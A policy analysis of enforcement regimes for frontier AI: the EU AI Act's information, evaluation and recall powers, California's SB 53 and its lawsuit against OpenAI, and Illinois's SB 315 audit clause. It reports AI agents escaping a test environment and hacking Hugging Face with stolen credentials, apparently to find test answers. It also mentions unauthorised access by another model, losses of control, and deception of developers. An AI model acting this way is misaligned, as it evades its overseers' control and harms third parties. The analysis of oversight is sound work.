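All developers of systemic-risk models have the same four duties, whether or not they sign the Code. Signatories can show compliance by following it, while others must, under Article 55(2), "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. The Commission would probably compare those means with the Code anyway, since it has no other detailed account of what compliance looks like.

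The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* promised signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that they could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The Act gives some support to the point about fines, since it requires the Commission to consider commitments made under a code when setting a fine. But signing gives no immunity, and the Code states that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

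At the start of August 2025, 26 companies were among the first to sign (Kroet, 2025). By September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others are smaller firms that probably have no systemic-risk model, so the safety chapter wouldn't apply to them.

Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) quotes xAI's complaint that the copyright provisions are "clearly over-reach". The company must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties, but on systemic risk it is in the same position as a full signatory. Meta refused to sign. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia article, reports that the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had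 not signed as of early 2026.

### From a question to a recall

In its FAQ on the enforcement powers, the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues with developers its "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where dialogue isn't enough. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks the formal powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI.

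The current text in the European Commission's *Article 91* lets the Commission request the documentation that the Act makes developers keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Commission can also send a request on behalf of the Act's scientific panel of independent experts.

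If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can conduct its own evaluation under Article 92, after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel, and the article doesn't require it to find the developer's answers insufficient first. The European Commission's *Article 92* provides for access to the model through an API (an interface for requests from software) or other technical means, "including source code".

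*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, goes much further. Access can extend to the model's weights, the infrastructure that runs it, and everything the developer's employees can reach. The European Commission can also make the developer switch off logging so that the company can't see what the evaluators are testing.

The Commission may appoint independent experts to do this work, either through an open call or directly from the scientific panel. It must consider any contracts they have had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. These contracts don't automatically disqualify an expert, perhaps because many people who know how to test frontier models have worked with the companies that build them. The developer can object to an expert but can't choose one, which removes the most obvious weakness of ordinary auditing, that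 companies choose their own auditors.

An Article 92 evaluation of compliance comes close to an audit in the accountants' sense because it has criteria, evidence and an independent examiner. But the article doesn't require a written conclusion that outsiders can read, and nothing requires evaluations to take place regularly.

Article 93 lets the Commission demand changes. The European Commission's *Article 93* lists three kinds:

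- measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which deal with matters such as documentation, copyright and having a representative in the EU;
- measures to reduce a systemic risk, if an Article 92 evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern";
- restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model.

The Act calls these demands requests, but the Commission can fine a developer that ignores one. Before a request is made, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the developer. If the developer offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter.

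The list leaves out Article 55. If a developer neglected its cybersecurity, the Commission apparently couldn't order it to meet its duty. The Commission would have to evaluate the model and find a serious concern, impose a fine, or restrict or recall the model, for which Article 93 requires only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate". This looks like a drafting error, because the most drastic remedy has fewer stated conditions than a milder one. A recall would also achieve little for a model whose weights anyone could download, because existing copies would remain available.

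Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation allows the Commission to impose interim measures, including blocking a release, before it opens formal proceedings. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage, and the evidence must suggest at first sight that the developer has broken the Act. But a developer might challenge this power in court, because Articles 91, 92, 93 and 101 of the Act don't mention interim measures.

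Finally, Article 101 sets the fines. According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, the maximum is 3 percent of the developer's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €20 billion in turnover could face a fine of up to €600 million. The Commission must find that the company acted intentionally or negligently, and that it did one of four things:

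- infringed the relevant rules of the Act;
- failed to answer an information request, or answered it incorrectly, incompletely or misleadingly;
- failed to carry out a measure under Article 93;
- withheld access to a model that the Commission wanted to evaluate.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission sends the developer its preliminary findings and allows at least 21 days for a reply. The developer can challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it. The Commission generally has five years from the infringement to act, but each investigative step restarts this period, up to a normal limit of ten years.

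The previous section described a company whose managers give 300 people access to weights that only 40 should have. If that company had signed the Code, the AI Office would hold its unredacted Framework and a description of its security measures, and could demand the access logs under Article 91. That is much more than New York can do. But the AI Office would still need a reason to ask for those particular logs, and none of the four articles mentions inspecting a company's offices.

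### The first four months of enforcement

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. That gap became embarrassing in July 2026, when OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post.

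Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) confirms that the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on schedule on 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, had postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems such as hiring software until December 2027 or later, but it did not delay these powers. The Commission can enforce the rules against models already on the market before August 2025 only from August 2027, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*.

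Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 24 August. Developers of systemic-risk models also received questions about Article 55. The AI Office has also opened a complaint tool and a whistleblower channel, which matter a good deal in a system without routine audits.

More than 30 developers received requests, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026). Some requests concerned the safety of the most advanced models, while others concerned copyright and transparency, especially at companies that had not taken part in the voluntary dialogues.

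On 11 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said it was time for developers to "get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents before.

In October, Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen disclosed that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about security, external evaluation and how they monitor use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, links these requests to the Hugging Face attack and to an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient. The requests may have been part of the August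 batch or a separate round.

Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, probably in part because its definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. If OpenAI's agents ran on an unreleased model, the company would have a serious argument that the Act didn't yet apply. The Commission could respond that Article 55 expressly includes risks from development, and that OpenAI signed a Code covering a model's whole life cycle. The dispute matters beyond this case because a company may test its most dangerous models for months before releasing them.

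In November the Commission asked both companies for more information, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

The Commission doesn't appear to have used its stronger powers yet. In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, several advocacy groups, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and other signatories urge it to follow up with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They complain that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and they want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results itself. That is a fair description of the routine system, because even outside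 evaluators' reports normally reach the AI Office through the developer. Article 92 already allows the Commission to check much of this itself, but it hasn't yet shown publicly that it can carry out such an evaluation.

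## California's SB 53: published promises enforced without an auditor

California's SB 53 requires each large frontier developer to write its own safety framework, publish it, and follow it. California has no power like the EU AI Office's to test a model, and no auditor checks whether developers comply. The Attorney General can sue over a breach only after someone notices it, usually someone inside the company or someone reading its published documents.

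The act took effect on 1 January 2026. Its wording has already caused two public arguments, one about what OpenAI's framework required before the company released a coding model and the other about whether OpenAI had to report the break-in at Hugging Face.

### What the Attorney General can sue over

The text that AGORA reproduces gives four grounds for a civil penalty against a large frontier developer:

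- failing to publish or send the state a compliant version of a required document;
- making a forbidden false or misleading statement;
- failing to report a critical safety incident;
- failing to comply with its own framework.

SB 53 doesn't specify how to count violations, each of which carries a penalty of up to $1 million. A company that skips a promised test on three models has probably committed three violations, but one that runs a single model for six months without a promised safeguard may have committed only one, because SB 53, unlike the FRONTIER Act, doesn't treat each day as a separate violation.

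To be "compliant" under the act, a framework only has to describe how the developer "approaches" each of the ten topics, which is a weaker check than the word suggests. One topic is the use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and a company could probably satisfy it by writing that it consults outsiders where appropriate. The Attorney General could sue a company for leaving out a topic but would struggle to sue over a weak answer.

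SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not misstate whether they have implemented and followed their frameworks. Neither prohibition applies to good-faith statements that were reasonable under the circumstances.

Both conditions of that exception have to hold. Suppose an executive announces that a new model passed every test in the framework, but the team never ran two of them. If the head of testing had confirmed in writing that all the tests were done, the exception would probably apply. If the executive only assumed this, the statement may have been sincere but would be hard to call reasonable.

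The exception doesn't extend to the duty to follow the framework. A developer that skipped a safeguard because it honestly misread its own framework has still broken the law, though its honesty could presumably reduce the penalty.

A developer has 30 days to publish a material change to its framework, so it could release a model under a weaker rule before the public learns of it. The state has no power to reject the developer's justification for the change.

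Incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, the agency that coordinates California's response to disasters. Reports include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of a model. Members of the public can file reports too, but the office must review only those from developers. A developer that learns more after filing may amend its report but doesn't have to. Disclosures of imminent danger to life, which are due within 24 hours, go to whichever authority suits the emergency, such as the police.

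None of this would help much in the earlier example, where a company gives 300 people access to weights it had reserved for 40. Nobody sends the access logs to the state, and the act doesn't expressly give any official the right to read even the unredacted framework. The state would most likely learn about the access from an employee, but an engineer who merely noticed the extra accounts would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, because SB 53's protections cover only staff responsible for handling such risks.

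### The audit that would have started in 2030

For a few weeks in the summer of 2025, SB 53 included an auditing requirement. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which published its final report in June 2025. Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, used SB 53 to put the group's recommendations into law. One of them was to use third-party assessments.

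The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for a hearing on 16 July, describes an amendment that would have required each large developer to undergo a third-party audit every year. The audits would have assessed compliance with the developer's own safety protocol, as the bill then called the framework. The requirement would have begun in 2030, to give the "nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow.

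Auditors would have had a much narrower job than under SB 1047. They would have checked whether the company did what it had promised, which an outsider with access to the records can often do, without having to judge reasonable care or unreasonable risk. The delay is harder to defend. A shortage of auditors is a real problem, but a firm has little reason to hire virologists and security engineers in 2026 if no customer has to buy an audit until 2030.

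Legislators had removed the audit requirement from SB 53 by 5 September. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), prepared for a second hearing on 11 September, lists it first among the cuts made "to address opposition concerns". Winshell's *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025) attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry, which is consistent with the committee's explanation. The Senate accepted the final text by 29 votes to 8 on 13 September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

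The two analyses together show how much else changed over the summer.

| Subject | Drafts of summer 2025 | Final act |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audit | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Content of the framework | Describes each topic "in specific detail" | Describes how the developer "approaches" each topic |
| Theft of model weights | Reportable | Reportable if it results in death or bodily injury |
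| Loss of control of a model | Reportable if it causes death, injury or financial or property damage | Reportable if it causes death or bodily injury |
| Model deceiving its developer, outside a test for this | Reportable | Reportable if it also shows materially increased catastrophic risk |
| False or misleading statements | Banned | Banned, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith |
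| Risk assessments of internal use | Published | Summarized confidentially for the Office of Emergency Services |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |

The drafts would also have required more public disclosure about outside testing. Transparency reports had to state how much access third-party assessors received before release, whether they were independent, and how the developer restricted what they could disclose. The final act requires only "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". It also no longer requires developers to explain how far outsiders could reproduce their assessments, which would have helped anyone trying to check them.

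Some changes strengthened the bill. The version of 8 July required developers to write, implement and publish their protocols. The final act also requires developers to "comply with" them, and it bans false statements about compliance. Under the earlier wording, a company could perhaps have argued that it had implemented a protocol by putting it into operation, even if it departed from the protocol once or twice, but the compliance requirement rules out that argument.

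Dropping the audit requirement made no difference in the law's first year, because the first audit was more than three years away, but the narrower definition of an incident mattered within seven months.

### OpenAI's framework and GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the company's Preparedness Framework, which sets out its safety commitments. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that the framework required. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) described the case as a possible first test of SB 53.

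The Midas Project and OpenAI disagree about which models need the special safeguards in OpenAI's framework, which are meant to stop models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project reads the framework as requiring them for any model with high cybersecurity risk, while OpenAI reads it as requiring them only if the model also has long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently over extended periods. OpenAI put its reading in the safety report released with the model, using the phrase "in conjunction with", and it conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous".

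Before any evidence mattered, an auditor would have to decide whether the safeguards were required. If the Midas Project is right that they were, there is very little left to investigate, because OpenAI itself placed the model in the high category and its defense is that the safeguards weren't required.

If OpenAI is right, an auditor would have to determine whether the model had long-range autonomy. The company told Nolan that the model did not demonstrate any, judging by "proxy evaluations" and the opinion of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. But OpenAI has acknowledged that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project points out that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already ranked first on global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. That is a decent reason to doubt OpenAI's finding, but it doesn't refute it, because a model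 can beat all its rivals at long tasks and still fall short of the level OpenAI had in mind, which nobody outside the company knows.

The Midas Project's better argument is that even if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Nathan Calvin, who had worked on SB 1047 and was by then general counsel at Encode, one of SB 53's sponsors, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. He said OpenAI was claiming ambiguity instead of admitting that it had neither followed its plan nor updated it.

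If OpenAI's statement materially changed its framework, SB 53 required the company to publish the revised framework and justify the change within 30 days. If the statement only explained what the framework had always meant, the company had nothing further to publish. Developers will therefore prefer to call a change an explanation. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it. It would be sensible to read safety frameworks the same way, but SB 53 has no such rule.

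Ambiguity in its framework helps OpenAI on one of the four grounds. The company said it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". If a court decided that OpenAI had misread its framework, that statement would be wrong, but the good-faith exception would probably protect it. The exception would not cover the failure to apply the safeguards.

The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and it doesn't appear to have brought a case under SB 53 over the release. Nolan mentions fines that could reach millions of dollars, depending partly on how long a violation lasted. The act bases fines only on severity and caps them at $1 million per violation, so the state would have to prove several violations to reach that range.

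Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach embarrassing because the law requires so little. In his summary, a company must "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan" of its choice and then neither violate it nor lie about it. That summary is fair, and it means that when a plan is unclear, there is no outside standard for judging the company, which gives companies a reason to write vague plans.

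In September 2026, the Midas Project made a second allegation. OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, but the group said the company released its Astra models without doing so (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). This sort of claim is much easier to check because outsiders can look for a document on a company's website, but they can't see which safeguards were running inside a model. Without auditors, SB 53 will therefore be most enforceable when companies have promised to publish something.

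### Whether OpenAI had to report the break-in

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face began while OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its AI agents. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's claim that the break-in involved about 700 agents and lasted two and a half days. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, apparently in search of answers to the test. OpenAI disclosed the attack publicly on 21 July. If it was a critical safety incident, OpenAI had to report it to the Office of Emergency Services by 5 August at the latest.

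This falls outside three of SB 53's four categories of critical safety incident, though most people would call it a serious loss of control. The act counts a loss of control or a theft of weights only if it results in death or injury, which no one has alleged, and harm involving five datasets is far smaller than the harm of a catastrophic risk.

The remaining category is deception, and nearly every part of it is arguable. The model must have used "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert its controls or monitoring. Breaking out of a closed environment subverts a control but doesn't necessarily involve deception. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), the agents used stolen credentials, which is deceptive, but the credentials gave them access to Hugging Face's servers rather than OpenAI's. Whether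 the agents also misled OpenAI is a question of fact, and most of the evidence is in OpenAI's logs.

The deception must also have happened outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI could say that the hacking happened during a hacking test.

That defense would probably fail, because the test was meant to measure how well the agents could attack the targets provided, not whether they would get around OpenAI's own controls.

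Finally, the episode must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Hundreds of agents broke into a real company without their developer noticing, which looks like evidence of that. But the act doesn't define the baseline for the increase, and OpenAI could reply that an intrusion that compromised a few datasets shows very little about the chance of 50 deaths. Only OpenAI could readily establish whether the models were trained with enough computing power to count as frontier models.

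*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Politico report that the event fell outside the state's disclosure and enforcement rules. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) also treats the law as not covering it, and reports that Wiener considers this a mistake. The deception category leaves more room for argument than either account suggests, though both may well be right about how the law works in practice. The developer first decides whether an event qualifies. If it decides against reporting, the state may never learn of the event, and if it does report, the report is exempt from California's public records law. OpenAI's public silence would therefore not show whether it had filed a report.

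The summer 2025 drafts would have made the answer much clearer. They covered a loss of control that damaged "rights in money or property", and a company that has to investigate and clean up an intrusion has probably suffered some financial damage. They also covered deception without requiring proof of increased catastrophic risk.

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed as a bill. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) also reported the request in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. OpenAI wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. According to Constantin, it proposed defining a serious incident as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information.

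That definition would cover the Hugging Face attack but not agents that compromised only OpenAI's own systems, because no third party would be involved. The request is also slightly wrong about where the gap is. SB 53's incident rules already cover models that a company uses only internally, which is why the reporting form includes a question about internal use. The main obstacle in July was the requirement of death or injury, which would also have applied if the agents had been running on a released product. California's proposed ASSURE Act would define incidents more broadly.

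### The suit California brought

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two statutes. The Unfair Competition Law (Business and Professions Code section 17200 onward) bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and Civil Code section 3494 concerns public nuisance, meaning interference with rights that a community shares. SB 53 doesn't appear in the caption, the complaint's introduction or Xinhua's summary of the claims.

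The state could still use a breach of SB 53 to support its case, because a business practice can be "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law if it violates another statute. SB 53 also provides that its duties add to those under other laws, so OpenAI can't argue that complying with SB 53 settles the matter.

Some of the allegations closely resemble violations of SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, while ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". Under SB 53, the state would have to show that a false statement concerned catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework, and that the good-faith exception didn't apply. Breaking an internal policy would count only if the policy was part of the framework. The older law has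 no casualty threshold and doesn't depend on what a developer chose to put in a particular document.

The state is also seeking stronger remedies against OpenAI than SB 53 provides. It wants court orders that would make the company stop the alleged practices and abate the nuisance, whereas SB 53's penalties section provides only for money. It also wants restitution and any profits from the violations.

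The total civil penalty depends far more on how a court counts violations than on the amount per violation, which is only $2,500 for each defendant. If the court counted only the roughly 80 times OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents, the two companies would owe about $400,000 between them, less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. If it instead counted each customer OpenAI had misled, a million customers would bring the total to $2.5 billion per defendant.

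OpenAI disputes the state's account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit singled the company out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, had strengthened its safeguards, and was working constructively with the Attorney General's office. No court has ruled on these claims yet.

Because no auditor had reviewed OpenAI's records, California had to seek them through its own investigation. Bonta's office announced the investigation in September and served a subpoena on September 30. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI responded with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications with outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The state sued about seven weeks after the subpoena, with much of the evidence still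 missing. An auditor with a legal right to the records could have asked for the list of incidents before anyone was preparing for court, though an annual audit wouldn't have prevented a fight over documents.

Several advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies four days before the state filed its suit. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) also relies on the Unfair Competition Law and seeks an injunction. The groups could not have sued for SB 53's penalties, but the older law allows private suits if the plaintiffs show that the conduct cost them money or property. That may be difficult for groups whose main complaint is danger to the public.

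### Incident figures and the Carnegie report

California hasn't yet published any figures on critical safety incidents. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must report yearly to the Legislature and the Governor, with anonymized and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The Attorney General must do the same for whistleblower reports.

For now, the available numbers come mostly from litigation, and they measure different things. According to Xinhua, the state alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's complaint cites reports that several companies were investigating dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of autonomous attacks and similar events. Its examples include a false tip to the police in Philadelphia and unauthorized access to an Australian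 government health database.

Very few of these events would meet SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. The first official report could therefore list few or no incidents for a year in which one company alone lost control of its agents more than 80 times. A legislator who read only that report might reasonably conclude that little had happened.

In their Carnegie Endowment report, published six days before the state's suit, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues treat incident reporting as one of the law's unfinished parts. They argue that California must ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents and decide how to triage it. They also want the state to settle which companies the law should cover and how detailed frameworks should be, because early choices will shape its approach for years. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute is a good reason to settle the level of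 detail soon. A framework that defined long-range autonomy, and stated whether both conditions had to hold, would have left the Midas Project and OpenAI much less to argue about.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues see SB 53 mainly as a way to produce evidence for later policy. They call it a critical first step and want California to strengthen the organizations that evaluate models and assess developers. They also warn that the state will have to respond to AI systems that fully automate AI research, which could make capabilities grow much faster than any yearly review of a framework allows for. (Some of the contributors have since moved to organizations with a stake in the law: one to the Office of Emergency Services, one to Anthropic and one to OpenAI.)

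Describing the law as "trust but verify" overstates its provisions for verification. The Office of Emergency Services can read the incident reports and risk summaries that developers send it, but the act gives it no power to inspect a company, test a model or demand the records behind a summary. The Attorney General can investigate, as the OpenAI case shows, but an investigation requires a suspicion, a subpoena and usually some cooperation from the company.

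## Illinois's SB 315: the first annual audit mandate, clause by clause

From 2028, Illinois will require every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor once a year. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that no other US state has such a rule. The law firm Akerman reports that SB 315 passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, and estimates that it covers perhaps a dozen companies. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, while several trade groups opposed it, mainly because of the audit requirement.

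Most of the act repeats California's and New York's laws. The audit clause takes up less than three pages of the text the Illinois General Assembly passed, and it leaves much for developers and auditors to settle between themselves.

### What the auditor checks, and from when

The auditor examines "compliance with the requirements of this Section", meaning Section 10. That section contains:

- the duty to write, publish, implement and comply with a frontier AI framework, and to review it every year;
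- the transparency reports for new models;
- the regular summaries of risk from internal use;
- the ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework;
- the rules on redactions and on the audit itself.

Law firms describe the audit's scope differently. Levi and colleagues and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) both describe an audit of compliance with the whole act. That is too broad, because incident reporting, whistleblower protection and registration are in other sections. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* limits the audit to the framework requirements, which is slightly too narrow.

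The difference matters most for incidents. An auditor has no general duty to check whether a developer told the state about a critical safety incident within 72 hours. But the framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to such incidents. If the developer commits there to reporting them promptly to the state, the auditor must check that commitment like any other.

The auditor mostly compares what a company did with what it promised. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) calls this task relatively modest, since the auditor doesn't judge whether the safeguards are adequate. That is mostly right, but the act's ban on misleading statements requires more of the auditor. If a company announces that its model gives no real help to someone building a biological weapon, the auditor must look at the tests behind that claim to judge whether it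 was misleading. The act excuses reasonable statements made in good faith, so the auditor may only have to decide whether the company had reasonable grounds for the claim.

An audit against a vague framework will be easy to pass. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights cites the commitment "we may also solicit external expert input", which a company can hardly break. SB 1047 would have required commitments specific enough for a third party to check, but SB 315 has no such rule.

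The framework duty and the audit duty both begin on 1 January 2028. A company that becomes a large frontier developer after that date has 90 days to hire an auditor. Legislators had planned to start in 2027, the Daily Herald reports. Most of the act's other duties still begin in 2027, according to Wilson Sonsini.

The clause requires a developer to "annually retain" an auditor, but it sets no deadline for finishing the audit and doesn't define the period the audit must cover. A company could apparently sign a contract in December 2028 and receive its first report well into 2029.

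### Who may do the audit

An auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm that once hired two such consultants could argue that it qualifies. Illinois does not license or register these auditors and has no board to discipline them, whereas California has legislated for a register.

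Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) explain in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* why the obvious candidates are poorly suited to the audit. The Malackowskis run an AI assurance company, so they have an interest in the answer. Large accounting firms know how to check an organization against stated controls, but they have not yet built frontier model expertise into that work. Specialized evaluation labs have the expertise, but they test models rather than audit companies, and many have research relationships with the developers.

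Malackowski and Malackowski overstate the act when they add that it forbids such relationships. It bars an auditor only if the auditor or the developer has a "financial interest" in the other, and it doesn't define the term. A lab that has published a paper with OpenAI could probably still audit OpenAI, but a lab that owned shares in it could not.

A lab that earns a quarter of its income from testing one developer's models is a harder case. In the everyday sense, it has a strong financial interest in keeping that developer's business. But the act expressly lets developers pay auditors for their services, so "financial interest" can't include every fee, and a court might limit the term to ownership and similar stakes.

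The developer may not let the audit's results determine whether or how much it pays the auditor. It can still choose its auditor and pick a different one the next year. The act doesn't require developers to rotate auditors, and it doesn't expressly stop an auditor from selling consulting services to the developer it audits.

### Standards for a new kind of audit

The auditor must work "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In American accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" is the name of the rules for auditing financial statements. Those rules cover matters such as planning the work, gathering enough evidence and documenting it, but they were not written for AI models.

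NetChoice (2026), a technology trade association, told legislators that no audit standards exist for frontier model safety, so companies could not possibly comply. This objection conflates the criteria an audit needs with the method for collecting evidence. Section 10 and the developer's framework supply the criteria, however vaguely, and auditors can borrow much of the method from existing practice. Checking who approved a release, or who had access to a server, is ordinary audit work.

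NetChoice's argument is stronger when the evidence comes from testing a model. Suppose a company promises in its framework to run a rigorous test for biological risk, and the test produces 10,000 transcripts. The act doesn't specify how many the auditor should read or whether to repeat part of the test. One audit firm might spend a month on this while another accepts the company's summary, and both could claim to follow best practice.

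SB 315 assigns no one to write binding rules for auditors, a job SB 1047 would have given to a state agency. The NYU Stern researchers suggest that Illinois's emergency management agency could issue non-binding guidance on what counts as an adequate audit. According to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the only generally recognized framework for managing AI risk is the one published in 2023 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal laboratory. That framework is voluntary and meant for organizations managing risk, so it would be more useful to an auditor for deciding what to examine than for deciding how thoroughly to examine it.

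(NetChoice also attacked a ban on "unreasonable catastrophic risk" and a rule about children's emotional distress. Neither appears in the text that legislators passed.)

### What the auditor may see

Developers must give auditors access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the act requires them to publish. The phrase also covers unpublished material. For example, an auditor needs access logs to check a developer's promise that only 40 engineers can reach a model's weights, and the developer would struggle to argue that those logs are unnecessary.

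Other requests are more doubtful. A model may not count as "materials", so an auditor who wanted to test one might have to rely on the company's goodwill. The clause doesn't mention interviews with staff either. A company might also refuse to share legal advice, because showing it to an outsider can waive privilege, the right to keep that advice out of court. When OpenAI and the Midas Project disagreed about what OpenAI's framework required, for example, an auditor would have wanted to read any internal legal memo on the question. Cooley (2026) advises developers to think about privilege before their first audit.

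The act doesn't provide for anyone to settle these disputes quickly. An auditor who doesn't get enough evidence can say so in the report or refuse to sign it. The Attorney General could then argue that the company had failed to have an audit performed "as required", a failure that carries a penalty.

Developers may also impose security measures on the auditor:

- restrictions on taking notes and on copying, keeping or removing materials;
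- review only on the company's premises;
- confidentiality requirements.

These security measures are sensible for model weights or instructions for making a pathogen, which a careless auditor could leak. But Malackowski and Malackowski expect a mature assurance profession to keep documentation that another professional can reproduce, and an auditor who can't take notes away will struggle to do that. If someone questioned the audit two years later, the developer would hold most of the evidence. The act limits access to what is reasonable but doesn't require the security measures to be reasonable.

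Confidentiality also raises the question of what an auditor should do if it finds an urgent danger. The act requires the auditor to produce a report but doesn't require it to alert the state in the meantime.

### The seven parts of the report

The auditor's report must include:

1. a description of whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10;
2. any material deviations, with an explanation and rationale, and any recommendations for improvement;
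3. a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the company has appointed senior staff to be responsible and given them real power;
4. a list of the people involved in the audit;
5. the auditor's procedures for managing conflicts of interest, and any conflicts those people have;
6. the methodology, and the nature of the information that the auditor reviewed;
7. the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

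The first item improves on SB 1047, which would have let an auditor describe a company without concluding whether it had complied. The sixth item helps readers judge how much weight to give the auditor's conclusion, since the act doesn't specify a level of assurance. For example, a conclusion based on four days of reading policies deserves little weight.

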